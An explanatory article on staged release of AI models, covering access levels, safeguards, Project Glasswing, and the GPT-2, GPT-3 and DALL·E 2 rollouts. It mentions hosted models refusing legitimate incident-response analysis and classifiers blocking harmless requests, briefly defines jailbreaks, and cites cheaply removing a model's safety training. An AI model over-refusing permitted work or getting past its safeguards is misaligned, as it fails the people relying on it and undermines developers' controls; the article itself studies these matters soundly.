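# Staged release of dangerous AI capabilities: how access has been widened after restricted previews

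## What staged release is and the case for and against it

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, each reaching more people or allowing more uses than the last. It usually begins with a restricted preview, in which only selected people or organisations can use the model. A widening is any later step that adds users, permits more uses or removes a safeguard. Many staged releases end in general availability, when any customer can use the model without individual approval, but some stop before that.

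OpenAI gave staged release its name in 2019, when it published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The worry then was machine-written fake news, but by 2026 it had shifted to models that find and exploit flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of mostly large American firms early use of its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software first. (Anthropic calls models at or above that level Mythos-class.) Such a model is dual use, meaning it is useful both for protection or research and for attack. Defenders miss flaws they could have fixed if the developer keeps it from everyone, but selling it to everyone gives attackers access on the same day as the people they attack.

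*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, open to programmers through an interface, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release fits this list a little awkwardly because it describes a change in access over time, during which a model can pass through several of the other levels.

### Four things that can widen

Heron, a hypothetical model, writes computer code and is good at finding security flaws. It comes in a small and a large version. On the first day, the developer offers the small version to fifty software firms inside a finished code editor, and Heron refuses to write working attacks. The developer can change any of four things about this release without changing the others: which version it offers, who can use it, how they get access, and what Heron refuses to do.

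One way to widen access is to let more people use the model. The developer could admit five thousand firms instead of fifty, and later every paying customer. Verified access, which OpenAI and Anthropic also call trusted access, falls somewhere in between. It opens more dangerous capabilities to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

Alternatively, the fifty firms could remain the only users, but Heron could start writing attacks for them to test their own defences. This changes what the model will answer. Safeguards, meaning any measures that make misuse harder, hold such answers back. They include training the model to refuse, filters, monitoring and account checks. A common safeguard is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks both requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Some developers send a blocked request to a less capable model instead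 of refusing it, which is known as a fallback. Classifiers also block some harmless requests by mistake. These mistakes are called false positives, and loosening a classifier to reduce them counts as widening access even if there are no new users. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so it widens what the model will answer without the developer's consent. A universal jailbreak works on a whole class of harmful requests rather than just one.

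How people reach the model matters too. In the code editor, the firms can do only what the editor allows. With direct hosted access, they can connect Heron to their own tools and run it all night, but it still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor use and withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters for download, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter a copy.

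Finally, the developer could give the same fifty firms the large version of Heron under the same rules. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that size is a blunt control, because GPT-2's smaller versions were weaker at harmless tasks as well as risky ones.

The settings can also move in opposite directions. A developer might open Heron to the public and tighten its classifier in the same week, so saying only that it "released" Heron leaves out most of what matters. Permission to use a model also doesn't guarantee the ability to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the two and counts resources and usability as part of access. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but it recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised processors (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*), which few small defenders own.

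### Why reversibility matters

Suppose that in the third week someone gets Heron to write attacks on payment systems. If the developer hosts Heron, it can close that person's account, tighten the classifier for everyone, or switch the model off. If the weights are public, none of these measures affects the copies people have already downloaded.

Shevlane's idea of structured access is to let people use a tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or modify it. This requires controls on who may use the model and for what, as well as controls that stop users from removing those limits. Withholding part of the software is a poor substitute. When Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last bit of code that produces text, users couldn't do anything with it unless they found replacement code online, which then let them use it without restriction.

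Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety test of an open model's published original is weak evidence about the safety of the altered copies people go on to use. They cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model, for under $200 of computing.

A developer can withdraw hosted access to stop future use, but an attack that Heron has already written can still be used. Withdrawal also works only if the weights stay secure. Solaiman records that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and that the weights leaked twelve days later.

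Open weights have defensive value. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that they let defenders adapt tools locally and respond faster, and that whether a model is tolerable depends on how well society can absorb the harm at the time. Commey describes a break-in that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated in July 2026. Commercial hosted models refused to process the attacker's real commands, so staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines. Irreversibility is a good reason to release open weights last, but it does not show that they should never be released.

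### The case for staging

The main argument for staged release in 2026 is that it gives defenders time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race. A defender must detect a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker needs only to detect the flaw and build a working attack, or to work backwards from the patch once it ships. If both sides get a new model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker's route is still shorter. If neither gets it, the existing imbalance remains. Early access for defenders alone gives them a head start. The paper assumes that attackers stay a generation behind during the early-access period, and its rates come from a panel of language models standing in for experts, so it clarifies the argument more than it tests it.

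Commey states the condition more exactly. Defenders must deploy protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. Call the defenders' deployment rate μ, the attackers' substitution rate λ and the length of the window τ. If both waiting times are random with constant rates, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)].

In Commey's illustrative baseline, attackers wait a little over a year on average (λ = 0.95 per year). If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2 per year), a three-month window succeeds about 35% of the time and a one-year window about 64%. No window, however long, succeeds more than 68% of the time, so past a certain point faster patching helps more than a longer window.

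The working paper *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares thirteen Glasswing organisations with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. The Glasswing group more than doubled its disclosures of software flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of its flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. However, the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to a second comparison group, large firms outside China, so the share may have fallen only because disclosures rose. The result is decent evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attackers became less successful. The paper also tracks when vendors issued fixes but does not measure whether anyone installed them.

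The time that staged release gives defenders is useful for more than running the model. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. She suggests using it for work such as training infrastructure operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had also urged a shift of effort towards reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows. These benefits depend on somebody using the time, and Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, doubt that this will happen by default. In 2025 they coined the term differential access for shaping access to AI so that defenders gain on attackers.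 Access to a powerful model will not do much for a hospital with no security staff to spare, and Ee and Kraprayoon argue that hospitals, water utilities and ports need finished tools and people to install them.

Another argument for staging is that it lets the developer observe real use at small scale. Customers do things that laboratory testers didn't think of, so a preview can reveal faults and false positives for the developer to fix before widening access. This works if early users resemble later ones, if the developer watches closely, and if the faults are common enough to turn up. If one request in 100,000 exposes a dangerous fault, a preview of 10,000 requests has about a one in ten chance of revealing it.

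Staged release also limits damage. If Heron's safeguards have a hole, fifty users will do less harm through it than fifty million, and the developer has a better chance of noticing it before more people get access. This assumes that harm rises with the number of users, which is roughly true for spam or fraud. But one user may be enough for a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, so protection there depends almost entirely on who the users are rather than how few there are. The argument also holds only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

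### Objections and replies

Restricting a model brings less benefit as rivals catch up. Commey reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that by July 2026 leading open-weight systems performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's 2025 evaluations, the lag was six to ten months. Once people can download an equivalent model for free, holding the restricted one back does little good, because its release would add little marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what other available tools already allow.

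Toner accepts that a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year, so she rejects indefinite restriction and defends a short delay that people put to use. She concedes that very fast progress could make the delay too short. Commey replies that restriction delays some groups more than others. At his illustrative rates, well-funded attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year and excluded defenders have a 50% chance, so withholding the model delays the defenders more. It delays opportunistic attackers most, because they have almost no alternative. Whether restriction helps depends on which of these groups does the most harm or good with the model, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how long each group would wait for a substitute.

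Staged release also raises concerns about fairness and market power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies deciding which defenders get the best tools. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, the security executive Jaya Baloo argues that restricting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. Mosk's data show part of this effect. Independent researchers, many of whom earn bounties for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos Preview, and those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch.

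But they stayed in the market and reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' code, which the model had not reached. Defenders of selective access also point out that millions of people run the chosen firms' software, so a repair at Microsoft protects many who never use the model. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could decide who gets access, and argues that wide distribution does not by itself spread power evenly, since organisations that already have money, data and legal authority can do more with a new tool. Toh and Jain would have regulators decide. These are proposals for a better system of selection, and they leave the complaint about developers choosing their own favoured customers largely unanswered.

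A small, friendly group also reveals little about how attackers behave. Cisco has no reason to spend a month hunting for a jailbreak, and criminals who find one have good reason to keep it secret until they can profit from it. The usual answer is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Toh and Jain want access for such testers in every tier above the lowest. But developers may not know which attacks to imitate. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that companies design these programmes without a full view of the threats, while the US government has classified intelligence. The critics seem mostly right on this objection. A preview among trusted firms can show whether a model is useful and how often its classifiers interfere with legitimate work. But to learn how well the model resists misuse, the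 developer has to rely on hostile testing and on admitting less trusted users while it can still withdraw the model.

Finally, calling a model "too dangerous to release" is good advertising for it. Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour managed access, admit that it makes developers' claims hard to verify. Commey adds that restricted access protects revenue and keeps customers dependent on the developer whether or not it improves security, so a company may restrict access more than the public interest requires. Developers' written policies constrain them somewhat by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory, but Landolt and colleagues observe that these policies cover whether to deploy a model but not when.

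Outside testing is better evidence that the capability was real and not a marketing invention. Mosk cites results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, on a benchmark that asks models to build working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. But a true claim can still help sell a product, and a high score does not prove that holding the model back prevents harm. Commey would have the developer make that case by naming the groups it means to delay, estimating how soon each could find a substitute, and saying what protection will be in place by what date. Outsiders could then check the reasons for a restriction against what happened.

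## GPT-2 (2019): larger versions released one at a time

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent English, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

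OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the automated production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, which had about 8% of the full model's parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed what to do.

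In the announcement, OpenAI set no test for the larger versions to pass. It promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI began to call its approach staged release in May, when it published the second version.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
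| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A first report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | The final report and a detector for GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower parameter counts for the same models.)

The May update also listed what OpenAI had considered before releasing the 355-million-parameter version: how easily people could get coherent text from each version and how much human effort that took, how soon other groups were likely to publish something similar, what people were already doing with the model, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. OpenAI judged this version substantially less risky than the full model and thought many groups could already train something as good. These factors are sensible, but OpenAI didn't say how much each one counted or what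 result would have stopped the release, so nobody could have used the list to predict the next one.

In February, OpenAI had wanted a reason to release more. By August, it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason to reconsider.

OpenAI put the model's weights online at each step, so it could not have recalled a version that turned out to be harmful. It gained that ability only with GPT-3 in 2020, which it offered as a hosted model.

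### Watching for misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), whose final version came out with the full model, divides potential abusers into three tiers. The lowest tier is people with few skills who are curious or have an ideological motive. The middle tier is people who can program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and the highest is well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-backed hackers.

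OpenAI watched public forums, where amateurs and spammers often discuss their plans. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to the press coverage in February. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had faded by May. In November OpenAI reported that it had found no malicious code, no instructions for misuse and no cases of misuse.

This is weak evidence about state-backed hackers, who have no reason to plan in public. Yet Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had argued in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the most likely abuser was a foreign government expanding an existing disinformation campaign. He estimated that training such a model would cost $50,000 to $100,000, which any government could afford. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

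### What the research partners found

While the public had the smaller versions, the full model was in effect in restricted preview, and four research organisations studied it under a non-commercial legal agreement with OpenAI. A team at the University of Oregon developed ways to test it for bias. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin examined whether its text became harder to detect after fine-tuning (further training on a specialised set of texts). Of the other two partners, one studied how readers responded to GPT-2's writing and the other studied how extremists might use the model.

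At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain first compared GPT-2's news stories with real ones. In one group of readers, 72% judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist presumably would, so the result reflects GPT-2 with human selection rather than GPT-2 alone.

For the final report, the Cornell researchers compared three versions of the model, with 200 respondents for each. The average credibility score out of ten was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote that the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

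With samples of this size, a difference of 0.19 could easily be due to chance. If individual scores typically fell about two points from the average, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about 0.2. The 0.65 difference between the 355-million and 774-million versions is more than three times that, so it is probably real. The study therefore supports OpenAI's reading that the final increase in size added little credibility.

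The comparison is a weaker argument for the whole sequence of releases, because OpenAI compared the full model with a version it had itself published in August. A developer that judges each version only against the previous one can reach a very capable model without ever taking a step that looks large. The scores also measure only how a single text strikes a reader, not how many usable texts a spammer could produce in an hour, which may matter more for spam.

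The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that the misuse was possible, though not that any extremist group wanted to do it or would win recruits that way. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plan, but it went ahead with the release after the Center reported that the model could be adapted for misuse. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI had never said what kind of finding would stop the release, so it is hard to tell whether a partner's findings could really have changed the plan.

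### Detecting machine-written text

In May OpenAI published about 250,000 sample texts for each version of GPT-2 at each generation setting. This let researchers study the full model's writing and train detectors on it six months before they could download the model.

OpenAI's own detector identified text from the full model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI estimated in August that a detector in everyday use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. For example, if a website had a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that erred on 5% of posts of either kind would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would flag only 990 human-written posts.

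OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that fine-tuning a model reduced detection accuracy further. It concluded that detectors would need to be combined with human judgment, public education and metadata (information about a text, such as which account posted it and when). It published its detector to support research, but acknowledged that attackers could use it to test whether their text would be detected.

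The nine-month delay produced a useful research tool, but nothing a website could rely on to filter out GPT-2's text when the full model was released. If the delay was meant to have defences ready first, it only partly succeeded.

### The students who built their own

Howard had guessed in February that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to reproduce GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Students made two of the attempts. By then Nvidia had also trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters.

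Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described his replication of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had never worked with this kind of model. Google gave him free use of its specialised processors, and he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He planned to publish the result on 1 July 2019 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

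On 13 June Leahy announced that he would keep his copy of GPT-2 private. By then he had learned, with OpenAI's help, that it was much worse than the original. In *Addendum* he reported that his model had a perplexity of 109.47 on a test called LAMBADA, compared with 8.63 for OpenAI's. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and a score of 10 is roughly equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words. Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as OpenAI's smallest version, but worried that somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better one.

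Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had more success, though they too had no experience of language modelling. In August, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million version, they published a full-size model that matched the original's perplexity fairly closely on most tests. *OpenGPT-2* values the computing at about $50,000 and credits Google with providing it. The students adapted code from Grover, a fake-news generator built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover's developers had also held back their largest versions at first, but the students didn't need them.

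The two Brown students, both novices, who had just copied GPT-2 argued that withholding it protected people only if it was difficult to copy. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) similarly treats the case as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have copied the model too. This is right, but both teams relied on free computing from Google, and Leahy's result shows that having the right hardware and OpenAI's paper did not guarantee a good copy. A careless spammer would probably have failed where a competent government team would have succeeded. The delay held off people who could do what the Brown students did for about six months, and everyone else for longer.

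After August, OpenAI's restriction on the full GPT-2 model protected very little, since anyone could download a model of the same size and similar quality from Brown University. The remaining argument for waiting until November was that the research partners needed time to finish. That was a reason to delay a decision, but the delay didn't keep the capability from anyone.

The Brown team also tried several times, without success, to reach OpenAI's researchers with technical questions. This was a damaging failure to communicate because OpenAI's plan relied partly on other groups choosing to wait. OpenAI said in August that it was often unclear whom to contact at other organisations, or how.

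People were still downloading the students' substitute for OpenAI's secret training data nearly 500,000 times a month after the argument over GPT-2's release had ended, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Copying the models has also become much cheaper. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that anyone could use Andrej Karpathy's code to retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

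### Judging the full model by the smaller ones

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported, among other findings, that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That finding was based mostly on weaker versions. Until August, the largest version the public could download from OpenAI had less than a quarter of the full model's parameters.

Few people may have wanted to abuse a text generator, in which case the full model was also unlikely to cause much trouble. Alternatively, many people may have tried to abuse the small versions and found them useless. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as the output became more reliable and coherent, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

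The value of the clean record depends on how likely visible misuse of the smaller versions would have been if the full model were dangerous. As an illustration, suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the full model is dangerous. If a dangerous full model would have meant a 90% chance of visible misuse of the smaller versions, seeing none should lower that estimate to about 2%. If the smaller versions were so weak that the chance of visible misuse was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 18%, and months of monitoring would have provided almost no evidence. Poor monitoring has the same effect, because undetected misuse also leaves the record clean.

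The GPT-2 evidence falls between these cases. The Cornell scores suggest that the 774-million-parameter version was nearly as convincing as the full model, so for fake news its record was a reasonable guide to the full model. But it had been public for less than three months, which is not long for somebody to plan and run a disinformation campaign, let alone for outsiders to discover it. The Brown copy adds a little evidence, because it made a full-size model public for part of the same period.

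The partners' work avoids much of this problem because they could test the full model directly. Direct testing matters most when a larger model can do something that smaller ones can't do at all, because people could use the smaller versions harmlessly for years without revealing anything about the new ability. GPT-2's versions differed mainly in how well they did the same thing, so judging the larger ones by how people used the smaller ones was less risky than usual.

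### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Some researchers dismissed the episode as a publicity stunt. Hugh Zhang made a more careful case for openness in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. On this view, OpenAI should have spread knowledge of GPT-2's abilities as widely as possible.

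Zhang is persuasive about fake news, but less so about spam or harassment, where volume causes much of the harm. Public awareness also doesn't require the full model's weights. OpenAI's announcement made headlines, and from May a website called Talk to Transformer let people try the released versions. Zhang also argued that GPT-2 was too incoherent to be dangerous, but he had linked to the wrong page of samples. He later added a correction saying that the correct samples were much closer to OpenAI's showcase examples.

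His practical suggestion was better: if OpenAI thought a short delay was necessary, it should commit to a release date. That would have eased some of the suspicion about its motives, but it would also have committed OpenAI to releasing the model whatever its partners found. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, challenged the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

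Cohen raised a different objection in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output. Grover's developers had reached a similar conclusion about their model.

OpenAI's detector is evidence against this. OpenAI built it on RoBERTa, a model that analyses text but isn't designed to write it, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* argues from the result that a good detector need not be a generator. The detector did need examples of GPT-2's writing to learn from, but OpenAI had published plenty of those in May. Cohen's point about fine-tuned versions is stronger. Attackers could make these from any weights they had, but outside researchers could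 not make them from the full model until it was public.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging the release would not help much because GPT-2 was too easy to replicate, but that doing so might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of the gradual approach but questioned the fanfare.

OpenAI's answer was close to Huyen's. Its policy director, Jack Clark, said that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, somebody would have to create them. In November OpenAI acknowledged that other groups had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its original plan in order to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process".

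This is an honest reason, but it means that the passage of time influenced the final release at least as much as the evidence did. The GPT-2 release showed that a developer could publish a model in steps, recruit outside researchers to study the strongest version early, and persuade at least a few other groups to hold back their own models. It could not show whether a developer would stop partway, because OpenAI never found what it considered a reason to stop.

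Clark later became more cautious about acting on predicted harms. Looking back in 2024, he stressed how hard it is to know in advance how severe a technology's effects will be, and warned against using imagined future risks to justify current policy (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still stood by one recommendation from February 2019, that governments should monitor more systematically how AI spreads and affects society.

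## GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 (2020–2022): waiting lists for hosted models

After GPT-2, OpenAI began selling access to its best language models instead of giving them away. On 11 June 2020 it opened a private beta of an API (application programming interface), which let customers' software send text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers and receive a continuation. OpenAI no longer had to hold back the larger versions, because it could cut off anyone who misused them. Instead it limited who could use GPT-3, what they could build with it and how much text they could generate, and it loosened these limits over the next seventeen months. In 2022 it also limited access to DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, and loosened those limits over about six months.

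OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, and small companies could use models that were too big and expensive for them to run. The third reason, the only one about safety, was that nobody could predict what people would do with the models, so OpenAI said it "feels inherently safer" to start with an API and broaden access over time. The need for revenue gave OpenAI a reason to widen access that it hadn't had with GPT-2, and that reason didn't depend on what the beta revealed about misuse.

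### Reviewing applications one by one

The API's first users included Reddit, the study-tool company Quizlet and the Middlebury Institute, which had also studied GPT-2. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that OpenAI would admit only qualified customers, who would pay nothing for the first two months. By late September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020).

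A developer with access could experiment, but could not launch a product until OpenAI had reviewed it. Reviewers asked how risky the product was, who would use it, how the developer planned to deal with misuse and how open-ended it was. OpenAI treated open-endedness as a key factor. For example, a propagandist would struggle to get much use out of an app that turns a teacher's notes into quiz questions, but a website that let users enter any prompt would give them most of what GPT-3 could do. The developer could make the website safer by having a person check the text, filtering it, restricting the topics or limiting the length.

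This was an early form of verified access, although OpenAI checked the product more than the person. OpenAI could allow quiz apps while it was still deciding whether to allow essay-writing apps, which is impossible once the weights are public. The weakness was that OpenAI had to rely on developers to describe their products honestly and police their own users. It did cut off products that had too few protections or were designed to do harm.

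OpenAI ran a separate programme for outside researchers but started with very few of them. By September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants and was prioritising work on fairness and representation. So in the early months OpenAI learned about misuse mostly from its own monitoring and a handful of academic partners.

### The end of the GPT-3 waiting list

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 on 18 November 2021. Tens of thousands of developers were already using the model in more than 300 apps by March of that year, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

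OpenAI (2021) attributed the removal of the waiting list to progress on safety. Over the previous year it had introduced versions of GPT-3 that followed instructions better, a service that answered questions more truthfully, and a free content filter that developers could use to catch harmful text. It could also review products before launch and monitor them for misuse. These are plausible reasons for widening access, but OpenAI did not publish the filter's error rate or how much misuse it had found, or say what level of either would have kept the list in place.

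OpenAI came closest to stating a criterion for wider access in its rule on adult content, which it banned because its system couldn't reliably tell acceptable uses from harmful ones. It said it intended to allow some uses in banned categories as its filters improved. This tied wider access to something measurable, but OpenAI would still have had to specify how reliable the filters needed to be.

After general availability, OpenAI still prohibited political campaigning, spam and malware, among other things, and still reviewed products before they went live. Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, couldn't sign up at all (AIwire, *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released*, 2021). But a spammer could use an account for experiments to generate spam without launching a product. Once anyone in a supported country could open such an account, OpenAI had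 to catch that kind of abuse through monitoring and limits on use.

### What OpenAI failed to foresee

Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described what the company had learned from nearly two years of hosting GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading material at scale, and, once it had a model that wrote code, for malware. It stopped hundreds of people and groups who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

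OpenAI had listed spam among its fears about GPT-2 and had banned it from the API on the first day, but it admitted that it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be. It also took longer to act where it had no clear policy. It did not say how many of the hundreds of cases were of each kind, or how much harm the offenders did before it caught them.

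OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because people running past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. Users could also still generate short posts in bulk. By 2022, OpenAI had come to think that such posts might be the greater danger, because they can draw attention to existing misleading material.

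The pilot is good evidence that the limit inconvenienced honest customers for little benefit. It is weaker evidence about propagandists, because OpenAI runs such pilots with only a few customers, and a firm that agrees to join a safety study is unlikely to be running a disinformation campaign.

OpenAI also found that academic tests didn't match the misuse it was seeing. Some measured only one narrow problem, such as occupational bias, and some used multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about what a model will write in open-ended responses. OpenAI began building its own tests and classifiers, and used them to clean the training data for later models. It had filtered GPT-3's data less aggressively than it might have because it had seen the model as an internal research project, not a product.

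These lessons support the argument that a developer should watch real use at small scale before widening access. OpenAI and its academic partners had worried about language models for years but had not guessed that fake medicine would be such a common use. OpenAI turned this into a general method, later called iterative deployment: assess the risks, start with a few users, study new uses in pilots, limit and monitor volume, review what went wrong, and then expand.

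### DALL·E 2: from 200 users to open sign-up

GPT-3's first customers used it commercially while academics were still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told a reporter in 2021 that perhaps the order should change for future models. OpenAI did change it for DALL·E 2. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that the company invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the model in February 2022, before anyone else could use it. One of their main suggestions was to give access only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI agreed.

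The DALL·E 2 preview began in April 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI (2022). Vox put the total at about 400, including OpenAI's staff and board members. None of them could use the images commercially. The content policy banned violent, sexual and political images. According to *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), it also banned anything about health. OpenAI also asked users not to share realistic images containing faces.

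OpenAI set out its concerns about DALL·E 2 in a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and the measures against them. The AI Incident Database quotes the card's warning that, without enough guardrails, such models could be used to produce many kinds of deceptive content and might lead people to doubt authentic images too. OpenAI also disclosed in the card that some safeguards had backfired. Removing sexual images from the training data, for example, led DALL·E 2 to produce fewer pictures of women in general.

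| Month in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Main restriction relaxed | Improvement OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 200 trusted users | – | – |
| May | Up to 1,000 more each week | Size of the group | Fewer than 0.05% of shared or downloaded images flagged |
| June | The growing preview group | Sharing realistic faces | Blocking of public figures' likenesses |
| July | 1 million people invited from the waiting list | Commercial use | Twelvefold gain on a diversity measure; more accurate filters, with no figure |
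| September | Anyone who signed up | The waiting list | More robust filters, with no figure |

In May 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI's system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, that would be at most about 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed violations.

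This rate is low, but it includes only the violations that OpenAI's system detected, and the users were people OpenAI had chosen or who had waited for an invitation. Jang also wrote that OpenAI believed the request about faces had limited harm, but gave no figure.

In June OpenAI stopped asking testers not to share realistic faces. They could now share them if the people depicted didn't exist, because OpenAI said it could block attempts to depict public figures, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. It was sensible to replace the request with a filter aimed at the harm OpenAI was worried about, because a rule that relied on goodwill would not have worked with a million users. OpenAI remained stricter about photographs that users uploaded. When the larger beta opened in July, it still rejected those with realistic faces, so people could not use DALL·E 2 to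 edit their own portraits.

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that varied the people in an image when the prompt didn't specify race or gender, as with "firefighter". It reports that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was added. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. Researchers who experimented with the tool noticed that it seemed to be quietly adding words such as "black" and "female" to their prompts.

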